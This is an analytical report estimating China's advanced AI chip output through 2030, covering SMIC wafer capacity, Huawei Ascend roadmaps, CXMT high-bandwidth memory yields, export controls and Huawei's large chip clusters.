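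Some of Nikkei's sources described a much larger official goal of adding another 500,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). SMIC's entire capacity, including its older processes, is 1.117 million 8-inch equivalent wafers a month. A 12-inch (300 millimetre) wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so this equals about 496,000 of the 12-inch wafers used in this calculation. The goal is a poor basis for a forecast because China would have to build the equivalent of a second SMIC in four years and use all of it for advanced chips.

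Meeting the targets also takes more than buildings and machines. An industry source quoted in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* says, "The key bottleneck is still the quality and quantity of the output."

#### Huawei's own factories

Huawei is also building factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. They cite reports that the factories they believe Huawei owns and runs could together make more than SMIC by 2026. Tom's Hardware describes two dedicated plants whose ownership is unclear. Once fully working, they could make more than SMIC's comparable lines do now.

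These plants could matter a great deal by 2028, but adding them to the national target of 100,000 wafers would be a mistake because Nikkei's report already includes several Huawei-linked chipmakers and Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker.

#### The eight-month delay

New capacity takes a long time to turn into chips. Suppose China met its target on the slower schedule, going steadily from 20,000 wafers a month in March 2026 to 100,000 in March 2028. By the end of 2027, it would be starting about 93,000 a month. But with an eight-month production time, the chips finished during 2027 would come from wafers started between May 2026 and April 2027, when starts averaged about 47,000 a month. Using the year-end figure would overestimate the year's output by a factor of two.

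### Is SMIC the limit?

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC would soon have enough capacity and that memory would limit Huawei's production from then on. They claimed that 20,000 wafers a month or fewer could produce "millions" of Ascend dies. That figure is too high, because the calculation above gives about 1 million a month for the Ascend 950's small dies. For the larger dies used at the time, 20,000 wafers would give only 1.6 million even if every die worked.

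Their broader point still holds after the correction. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. These need 2.1 million good dies, or about 3,600 wafers a month before packaging losses. SMIC should be able to make that many even if Nikkei's low figure is right.

Reports from late 2026 nevertheless describe a severe shortage. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* says that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek must wait more than a year for the latest chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for China than chip design.

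SMIC's reported utilization rate of 97.3% for the third quarter is weak evidence that its advanced production lines are full. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) defines the rate as total wafer output divided by estimated quarterly capacity. The rate therefore covers the whole company, which makes mostly older chips for consumer electronics, cars and other products. If SMIC's advanced capacity is between 20,000 and 45,000 wafers a month, it is only 4% to 9% of the total. Half of that advanced capacity could be idle and the company-wide rate would be only a few percentage points lower.

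SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the company had slowed its engineering and research wafers to make room for orders from impatient customers, according to 聯合新聞網's *中芯趙海軍：預計2026年營收超過120億美元 年增近3成*. Chipmakers use these wafers to find defects and develop their next process. If SMIC slowed them on its advanced lines, it gained some output now but gave up better yields later. It planned to start more of these wafers again in the fourth quarter.

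Long waits for Ascends don't show whether Huawei is short of logic dies or memory. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI consider high-bandwidth memory the tighter limit. But half of the Ascends that Huawei planned for 2026 are 950PRs, which use a more plentiful kind of memory, so the supply of logic dies is more likely to limit their production. Tom's Hardware reports that the planned 750,000 units will probably fall short of demand and that prices have risen by about 20%.

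The accounts from 2025 and 2026 are compatible because SMIC can make enough dies to match China's supply of high-bandwidth memory and still make far fewer than Chinese customers want to buy. In Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Zhao says the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that will last until at least mid-2028, and that computing chips may stay scarce after that.

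Phone chips also use the same supply of wafers. Forty million phone chips the size of the Kirin 9020 would take about 10,400 wafers a month, more than half of Nikkei's estimate for the whole country. Patel and colleagues point out that Huawei could make fewer phone chips, since other Chinese phone makers can still use TSMC. That would free a lot of capacity quickly, but Huawei would have to give up part of a large business.

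A reasonable working assumption for chips finished in 2027 is that China's factories start 20,000 to 60,000 advanced wafers a month and use between a third and a half of them for AI chips, or roughly 7,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. At a 35% yield, that would be enough for 2 to 9 million chips the size of the Ascend 950 over the year, shared among all Chinese designers. 15,000 wafers a month would be enough for 4.5 million. In most of this range, the supply of logic dies would not be the tightest limit on China's output that year. It would become the tightest limit if wafer supply were at the bottom of the range and the yield were 20%, which would allow only about 1.2 million chips.

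### Tool controls and the MATCH Act

The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and restricted sales of the best DUV machines in 2023. According to the Hindustan Times article, China's share of ASML's equipment sales still rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, and one estimate is that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

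When Washington announces new export controls, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese factories use the time to stock up, as Patel and colleagues describe. The rules also still allowed ASML in 2025 to sell China its NXT:1980 machine, which can make 7 nm-class chips, and some SMIC plants were among the permitted buyers.

Making AI chips doesn't require many of these machines. Suppose a 7 nm-class wafer needs 35 passes through an immersion machine and each machine handles 4,000 passes a day. One machine could support about 3,400 wafers a month, and about 30 could support 100,000. Many of the 340 machines may be unsuitable, and most are used to make older chips or memory. But if Beijing had to choose, it could move some of them to AI chips and accept fewer chips for cars and appliances. Cutting off sales of new DUV machines would therefore hurt China's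 AI chip production less than its chip industry as a whole.

Cutting off maintenance could do more. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, now before Congress, would restrict both sales and servicing of chipmaking tools. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version would first give Washington 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, to persuade its allies to adopt similar controls. If diplomacy failed and more delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose restrictions on foreign toolmakers itself. Repairs and software updates at certain Chinese factories would then need a licence, which the department would normally refuse.

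The sponsors want to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes, and Congress will decide within weeks. The Dutch government is lobbying hard against it. If it became law at the end of December, the first deadline would fall in late May 2027 and the extended one in late August. Because an Ascend processor takes eight months to make, a ban on new machines would hardly affect the supply of finished chips before early 2028. Chinese factories would also have months to order more machines before the ban took effect, though Zhao says toolmakers are already taking longer to deliver.

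The effect of a servicing ban is hard to predict. Multipatterning depends on precise alignment, so poorly maintained machines would probably produce more defects long before they stopped working. If defects rose by half, the yield of a 400-square-millimetre die would drop from 35% to 21%, and 20,000 wafers a month would make 3.6 million chips instead of 6 million.

Opponents of the bill argue that it would speed up China's development of its own tools. ASML's chief financial officer is among them, and he has an obvious interest because ASML expects about 20% of this year's sales to come from China. Still, some evidence supports the argument. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of China's chipmaking-tool sales has grown from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter this year. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in the Hindustan Times article expects that without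 ASML's service, a Chinese company could hire ASML's local staff, take its machines apart and learn from them. A strict MATCH Act would most likely lead to fewer Chinese AI chips in 2028 and 2029 and better Chinese tools some years later.

### Chinese lithography machines

China has begun making its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). SMIC and Huawei are testing one from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. Huawei funds many of the suppliers and presses factories to try their machines, according to a Financial Times investigation described in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc writes that the main machine contains lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Until China can make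 comparable lenses, it can't count on building these machines in large numbers.

VietTimes puts Chinese production at about five DUV machines a year. That is small compared with an installed base of more than 340, but it could still matter for AI chips. If the new machines worked as well as the one in the example above, five of them would support about 17,000 additional advanced wafers a month. They probably won't work that well for some time, because multipatterning needs better alignment than most other work. It is more realistic to use them first on less demanding layers, which would free ASML's machines for the fine ones.

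An EUV machine would change far more, because SMIC could then print its finest layers in fewer passes and move to denser processes. According to the Russian article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China is developing one but gave no date.

The most concrete public evidence is a prototype light source. The start-up Langdao Silex displayed it switched off in October and claimed an output of more than 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company probably measured this where the light is produced, before the collecting mirrors absorb some of it. ASML's early test machines reached 11 watts in 2012, measured further along the light's path, and later machines with 125 to 150 watts were still too weak for high-volume production. With a tenth of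 the light, a machine needs roughly ten times as long to expose each wafer.

Langdao expects to sell its light source in three to five years. Engineers would then need to combine it with extremely precise mirrors, a stage that positions the wafer, and many other components. According to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), experts doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Some of them think the announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. Secret projects could be further along than the public ones, but even a Chinese prototype that worked today would be unlikely to add many AI chips before 2030. Chipmakers only began mass production with EUV around 2019, seven years after ASML's 11-watt machines.

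## Estimating how much memory China can make, and the output it allows

China's factories can probably make enough logic dies for at least 2 million AI chips in 2027. Many of those chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which no Chinese company yet makes in large volumes. In 2025 Huawei depended mostly on foreign HBM, much of which China had stockpiled before the United States restricted its sale. That stock is running out, and the main replacement source is CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), a Chinese company that has to discard most of the HBM it makes.

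### Stacking and its losses

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. The manufacturer etches narrow holes through each memory die and fills them with metal to form through-silicon vias, which carry power and data between layers. One CXMT chip may have about 3,000 of these vias, according to *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), a Russian article relaying a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun. The manufacturer then thins the wafers, adds tiny metal bumps and bonds 8 or 12 memory dies on top of a base die.

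The vias take up space that could have held memory. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), one of SK Hynix's ordinary memory chips stores 85% more bits per square millimetre than the company's HBM3, the generation that the Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022.

Stacking multiplies the losses because one bad bond can ruin all the good dies in the stack. If each bond succeeds independently:

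stack yield = (yield per bond) ^ (number of bonds)

| Yield per bond | 8 memory dies | 12 memory dies |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

Real stacks do worse than this as they get taller. Slight tilts that are harmless in a short stack can add up to a failure in a tall one, and taller stacks need thinner dies, which warp and break more easily. Manufacturers can test dies before stacking them, so they often quote one yield for the dies and another for stacking and packaging. Multiplying the two gives the share of the original silicon that ends up in working HBM.

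AI chips need this memory mainly when they generate text, because they reread the model's weights for every token. They also reread a stored record of the conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer, so models that reason at length need more memory and more bandwidth. Reinforcement learning also needs more of both, because much of it consists of generating answers. Pretraining depends more on arithmetic. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* concludes that Nvidia's advantage is greatest in training and that Huawei competes better in inference that is limited by memory bandwidth. Huawei can compete there only if its chips have enough fast memory.

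### The stockpile

On 2 December 2024 the United States announced controls on HBM, most of which took effect at the end of that month. They cover any stack with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area, including many made outside the United States, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The controls need to cover foreign-made stacks because two of the three big suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are Korean.

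Chinese buyers had months of warning. In their study of Huawei's production, Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone sent China 11.4 million memory stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

Epoch AI estimates how much of this Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

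- Huawei's share, assumed to be 80%: 10.4 million stacks.
- Used in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight: about 6.1 million.
- Used in total, if packaging ruined a fifth of the chips: 7.6 million.
- Left over: 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses.

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because it thinks Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 and so saved some of the stockpile. That brings its estimate for 2026 to 430,000 910Cs, after which it expects the stockpile to be gone. Huawei can't use the remaining HBM stacks in the Ascend 950DT, which needs larger and faster ones.

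New foreign memory still reaches China. The December 2024 rule restricted exports of separate HBM stacks but allowed exports of finished processors containing HBM if the processors were slow enough at arithmetic. Middlemen shipped such processors to China, where buyers removed the memory and reused it. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this route had closed. But *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, June 2026) reported that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3, partly through offices and partners in third countries. This memory can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

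### How many wafers CXMT will use for HBM

CXMT makes plenty of ordinary memory. Forecasts of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) output depend on how many of its wafers it converts to HBM. Most analysts start from these SemiAnalysis estimates, which Wang and colleagues published.

| End of year | HBM wafers a month | All DRAM wafers a month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
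| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

CXMT has a strong financial reason to convert fewer wafers to HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide shortage has raised the price of ordinary DRAM so much that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026. Its stock market prospectus doesn't mention HBM at all. Wang and colleagues assume that the government will press CXMT to make more HBM anyway, so their figures for 2027 and 2028 depend partly on a forecast of Chinese industrial policy.

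CXMT can afford to go along with this. It made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). A new HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of the year, is also evidence that the company is serious. The plant's reported capacity is 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a wafer, this matches the SemiAnalysis figure for the end of 2026. If it is a finished stack, the plant could supply memory for only about 90,000 Ascend 950DTs a year.

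### What a one-fifth yield does to the forecasts

The Hindustan Times reported in December 2026 that only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 output was usable. Chosun had reported in September that 25% to 30% of CXMT's eight-layer stacks passed the first stage and about 70% of those passed final testing, a similar overall yield of 18% to 21%. In June, Wang and colleagues had assumed a slightly higher yield of about 25%, based on 35% for the dies and 70% for the later steps. The December figure may repeat the September one, so it is weak evidence that yields did not improve during the autumn.

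Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to be enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, each with four 24-gigabyte stacks. A rough reconstruction shows how this estimate depends on yield. It uses Wang and colleagues' yield and assumes that CXMT's dies are as dense as those in SK Hynix's HBM3.

- **Wafers:** Epoch AI allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. If CXMT's HBM production grew steadily from almost nothing at the start of 2025, chips finished in 2026 would use about 106,000 wafers.
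- **Stacks per wafer:** A wafer holds about 417 dies of 3 gigabytes, enough for 52 eight-layer stacks. With a 25% yield, about 13 of them work.
- **Huawei's supply:** CXMT makes about 1.35 million working stacks, and Huawei gets 75% of them. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller company, makes a tenth as many as CXMT and sells them all to Huawei. Together that is 1.15 million.
- **Chips:** Divided by four, and with packaging losses of 20%, this is enough for about 230,000 chips.

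At a yield of 20%, the result falls by about 20,000 H100e to about 190,000, a drop equal to only 2% of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

If the reported 20% yield covers only stacks made from dies that had already passed a test, it must be multiplied by the 35% die yield. Only 7% of the silicon would then end up in working HBM, enough for Huawei to make about 65,000 950DTs. This reading seems less likely, because the reported figures are so close to Wang and colleagues' yields for the whole process, but forecasters who use the 20% should check what it covers.

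Yield matters much more by 2028, when CXMT should be using many more wafers. Epoch AI expects yields to improve by then, and its numbers imply that Huawei will get around 270 million gigabytes of Chinese HBM that year. In the reconstruction above, that would require a yield of about 40%, or less if CXMT's dies become denser. The table shows how Epoch AI's forecast of about 1 million H100e would change with other yields.

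| HBM yield in 2028 | Huawei's output using Chinese HBM (H100e) | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 million | 0.5% |
| 40% | 1.0 million | 1% |
| 70% | 1.8 million | 2% |

A yield of 40% in two years looks achievable for CXMT. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets* reports that SK Hynix's yield for HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, approached 80% in 2024, though its yields for the through-silicon vias had been only around 40% to 60%. CXMT has less experience and less access to advanced equipment, and it is also switching to HBM3E. Reuters reported in October that CXMT would begin limited production within two months, with yields of 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. That is mildly encouraging because it is no worse than CXMT's reported yield for HBM3, but in tests the new memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E.

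### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's September 2026 model estimates Huawei's total output by matching each Ascend model to a source of memory. Converting to H100e requires only one more number, the speed of the 910C. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives 300,000 teraFLOPS at 16 bits for a system of 384 chips, or 781 per chip. This is 0.79 times the speed of an H100.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
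|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's, which is estimated at 23 million H100e for the year. Huawei's chip count is consistent with a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Epoch AI, that the company expects to ship 1.5 million.

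In this estimate, chips with foreign memory make up 43% of Huawei's computing power, and chips with Chinese HBM only 14%. The largest share comes from the 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks uses a relative of LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth. In an image said to show the chip, the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

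Tom's Hardware, however, reports that a Huawei card built on the 950PR carries 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei calls the memory its own HBM and hasn't said who makes it. If all 750,000 chips used true HBM, they would need 84 million gigabytes, about three times Huawei's full-year supply from Chinese companies in the reconstruction above. Epoch AI's explanation fits the known supply much better. But if Huawei did have an unknown source of HBM on that scale, the rest of the forecast would be far too low.

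The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of the total. Epoch AI looked at two distributors that allegedly supply smuggled HBM, treated unusually high revenue as sales of smuggled memory, and divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. If buyers paid three times as much, the same money would buy memory for about 27,000 950DTs instead of 80,000. The figure would be higher if smugglers also used other companies.

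Errors in the estimate for Chinese HBM would change Huawei's total output in 2026 very little. Tom's Hardware found no confirmed HBM production at XMC, and TrendForce puts the time from wafer to finished HBM at more than two quarters. If XMC makes no HBM, production takes seven months and the yield is 20%, Chinese HBM would supply about 125,000 chips instead of 240,000, but total output would fall by less than 7%.

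The end of the stockpile will have a larger effect in 2027. By the same wafer calculation, with a yield of 20% to 25%, Huawei would have enough Chinese HBM for roughly 640,000 to 800,000 950DTs, or 320,000 to 400,000 H100e. With another 750,000 950PRs, its output would be 700,000 to 800,000 H100e, slightly less than in 2026. So even if CXMT tripled its supply to Huawei, it would only about replace the foreign memory. Huawei could raise its output by making more 950PRs if SMIC can supply the logic dies.

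### Domestic memory, smuggling and a 2030 scenario

Epoch AI's best-known result is that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. Its output would grow from roughly 0.1 million to 1 million H100e a year, while Nvidia's would grow to nearly 100 million. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

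The 1% leaves out chips with ordinary memory, which China can also make, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast of everything Huawei could make without foreign parts. Another 750,000 950PRs in 2028 would add 0.38 million H100e, more than a third of Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM. Huawei's published roadmap through 2029 shows no later chips of this kind, but Huawei has already made one to get around a shortage and could do so again.

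Epoch AI also calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, still only 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers such a large flow implausible.

For 2030, Epoch AI optimistically assumes that Chinese memory makers will together make 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of the year, with 30% going to HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Epoch AI treats this as a rough scenario because it had to guess the arithmetic speed and memory of a future Ascend chip.

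This scenario would probably run into a shortage of logic dies. Providing 12 to 18 million H100e would take 24 to 36 million Ascend 950s. At the 35% yield used earlier for SMIC's dies, that would require 80,000 to 120,000 advanced wafers a month. SMIC's next process might cut this to 50,000 to 80,000, and a better chip design could cut it further. But even 50,000 would be half of the 100,000 wafers a month that China wants to reach, and some of those must also go to phone chips and other chip designers. Epoch AI notes that its estimates through 2028 become upper bounds if logic dies or packaging run short before memory does.

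### From memory to chip performance

Epoch AI splits the gap in output between Nvidia and Huawei into two parts: how much usable HBM each company has, and how much arithmetic speed it gets from each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Both multiplied | nearly 200-fold | about 100-fold |

These figures count only Chinese HBM for Huawei. If Huawei had as much memory as Nvidia, it could make 37% as much computing power in 2026 (1 ÷ 2.7) but only 11% in 2028 (1 ÷ 9). Smuggling in ten times its domestic supply also gives 11%, because Huawei would then have 11 times as much memory as before, enough to close the whole memory gap. The remaining gap in computing power comes from Huawei's weaker chips.

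An extra gigabyte of HBM would add to Huawei's output in both years, but it would close much less of the gap with Nvidia in 2028. Huawei can't keep up on speed mainly because SMIC's processes are less advanced.

Nvidia's choices also explain part of the change. Epoch AI assumes that Rubin Ultra, which it expects to be Nvidia's main chip in 2028, will have 256 gigabytes of HBM. Earlier reports said 1 terabyte, and more recent ones say Nvidia is considering as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is scarce. With 1 terabyte per chip, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte would be only a little over twofold, and the same supply of HBM would be enough for about a quarter as many chips. The total gap would then be about 25-fold instead of 100-fold.

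Huawei could also put less memory beside each logic die. The same supply of HBM would then support more total computing power, but each chip would have less room for large models and long conversations. The bigger obstacle is again SMIC, which would have to make more working logic dies.

### More optimistic estimates

According to the Hindustan Times, the investment bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could provide almost 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, compared with 40% in 2025. This is compatible with Epoch AI's 1%, because UBS compares Chinese chips with all the chips China gets, while Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide output. If Chinese companies made 1 million H100e in a year and imports added only 0.1 million, the domestic share would be 91%. A high share can therefore mean that China makes a lot of chips or that it can import very few.

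There is more room for optimism about the share of its wafers that CXMT uses for HBM. Patel and colleagues argue that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers. If CXMT used half of its wafers for HBM in 2028, instead of the fifth in the SemiAnalysis forecast, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would rise from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100e. That would be a large gain for Chinese developers, though still less than 3% of Nvidia's output.

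To do this, CXMT would need many more machines to make through-silicon vias. American export controls cover some of these machines, but Epoch AI lists etching machines from Japan's Tokyo Electron as uncontrolled, and Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. Half of CXMT's wafers could otherwise make a great deal of DRAM for phones and servers, and during a shortage Beijing would have to take that supply away from other Chinese companies.

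There is good evidence that memory has held back Chinese chipmakers. In 2025 Beijing asked American negotiators to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or TSMC's services, according to Patel and colleagues. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production.

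But a forecast based on HBM alone has already been too low. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026. Their forecast of CXMT's supply was about right, since the 2 million smaller stacks they predicted contain as much memory as the 1.35 million in the reconstruction above. They also mentioned LPDDR as an alternative but considered it unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Huawei then planned half of its 2026 output around a chip that probably uses memory similar to LPDDR. If Epoch AI's estimates are also too low, the most likely reason is that Huawei will find more uses for chips without HBM.

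## From chips to working training clusters

Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 880,000 H100e is the sum of its chips' peak speeds. Chips run below their peak in practice because data arrives late, software is imperfect and hardware breaks down. Huawei's Ascend chips already handle inference well enough for DeepSeek to serve many of its users with them. It is much less clear whether they can handle the full pretraining of a leading model.

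### The Ascend 950DT against Nvidia's chips

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipped | late 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Peak 8-bit speed (petaFLOPS) | 1 | 2 | about 5 |
| Peak 4-bit speed (petaFLOPS) | 2 | – | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 3.4 | 8 |
| Price | about $20,000 | – | about $40,000 |

The B300 computes almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4 bits and about five times as fast at 8 bits, but it has only twice the memory bandwidth. The 950DT has slightly more bandwidth than the H100. This comparison uses the 3,352 gigabytes per second that LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists for the H800, which has the same memory as the H100.

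Epoch AI assumed the $20,000 price for the 950DT because Huawei doesn't publish one. At that price, the B300 gives 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips tie on bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei has since told customers that it was raising the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If $20,000 was the old price, the new one is $32,000, and the B300 gives 5.4 times as much arithmetic and 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar. These ratios assume that a B300 costs $40,000, but few Chinese companies can buy one at that price.

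On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published data from its own service at a busy time of day, which is much rarer than specifications. The data compare the 950DT with an unnamed rival running the same model, V4.1-Flash. The industry widely believes the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*. The figures for processing prompts come from TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*.

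| | Ascend 950DT | Rival chip | Ascend's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt tokens processed per second, per chip | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Tokens per second for a single user | 138 | 239 | 58% |
| Revenue per chip per hour, at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan | 37% |

The Ascend 950DT did better here than its arithmetic speed would predict. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100e, so the 950DT has about a fifth of the B200's 8-bit speed, yet it processed prompts a third as fast and earned more than a third as much. For serving this model, a 950DT is therefore worth about 0.8 to 0.9 H100e instead of 0.5, if the B200 is also 2.5 times as fast as the H100 at this work. The comparison covers only one model on one afternoon, and other developers should expect less from the chip because DeepSeek had spent months tuning the model and its software for it.

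One user sees a speed of 138 tokens per second, which the headline of 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) wrongly gives as the output of one chip. A chip serves many users at once, and TecnoAndroid puts its total output at about 6,800 tokens per second. DeepSeek also reports that each Ascend handles 929,600 prompt tokens per second, but this includes tokens whose calculations were already stored in a cache. On average, 97.2% of a prompt was cached, so the chip computed only the other 2.8%, which is the 26,030 in the table.

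### Huawei's revised roadmap

In September 2026 Huawei brought its next chip forward by three quarters and gave specifications for two later ones. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*, except for the H100e scores, which are derived from the 8-bit speeds.

| Chip | Due | 8-bit speed (petaFLOPS) | 4-bit speed (petaFLOPS) | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | H100e |
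|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 | 1.8 |
| 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 | 3.6 |

Epoch AI concluded before this revision that Huawei's chips would stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It expected the 970 to come close to the B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 itself. The new roadmap changes that comparison in different directions for different uses:

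- **At 4 bits**, the 970 now slightly beats the B300, which makes the lag about three years. Huawei's 2025 plan gave the 970 only 8 petaFLOPS.
- **At 8 bits**, the 970 has become slower (3.6 petaFLOPS instead of 4). The first Ascend to beat the B200 is the 980 in 2029, between four and five years later.
- **In memory bandwidth**, the 960DT would pass Blackwell's 8 terabytes per second in early 2027, just over two years late.

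So three to four years is still a fair single figure, but the separate figures for inference and training now differ more. Inference benefits from 4-bit speed and bandwidth, while training mostly needs 8-bit or 16-bit speed. Even the 980's 4-bit speed would be lower than the 35 petaFLOPS that Nvidia gives for training on its Rubin chip, due in late 2026.

The revision has a larger effect on the gap at a given moment. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027 (Rubin's 35 petaFLOPS divided by the 950's 2). If the 960DT arrives on time, the ratio will be 8.75 for most of the year.

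All of this is a plan, though Huawei did deliver the 950DT in the quarter it had promised. If the 960DT is scarce, the most likely reason is a shortage of memory. The chip is twice as fast as the 950DT but has three times as much memory as the 96-gigabyte version in Epoch AI's production estimates. The same supply of memory would therefore provide a third less total computing power if it went into 960DTs instead of those 950DTs. Huawei could start selling the 960DT in early 2027 and still use the older design for most of the Ascend chips it makes that year.

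### Joining many weak chips

Both companies use their fastest links to connect a group of chips so that the group works almost like one large chip. Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips with much larger groups. Its CloudMatrix 384 is built from Ascend 910Cs, and the successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is built from 950DTs.

| System | Chips | Link speed per chip, one way (terabytes per second) | Total H100e |
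|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | about 180 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | about 300 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, as shown in July 2026 | 1,024 | 1.0 | about 520 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, full size | 8,192 | 1.0 | about 4,100 |

The CloudMatrix shows that the strategy can work. Each 910C is less than a third as fast as a B200, but the whole system has 1.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia rack.

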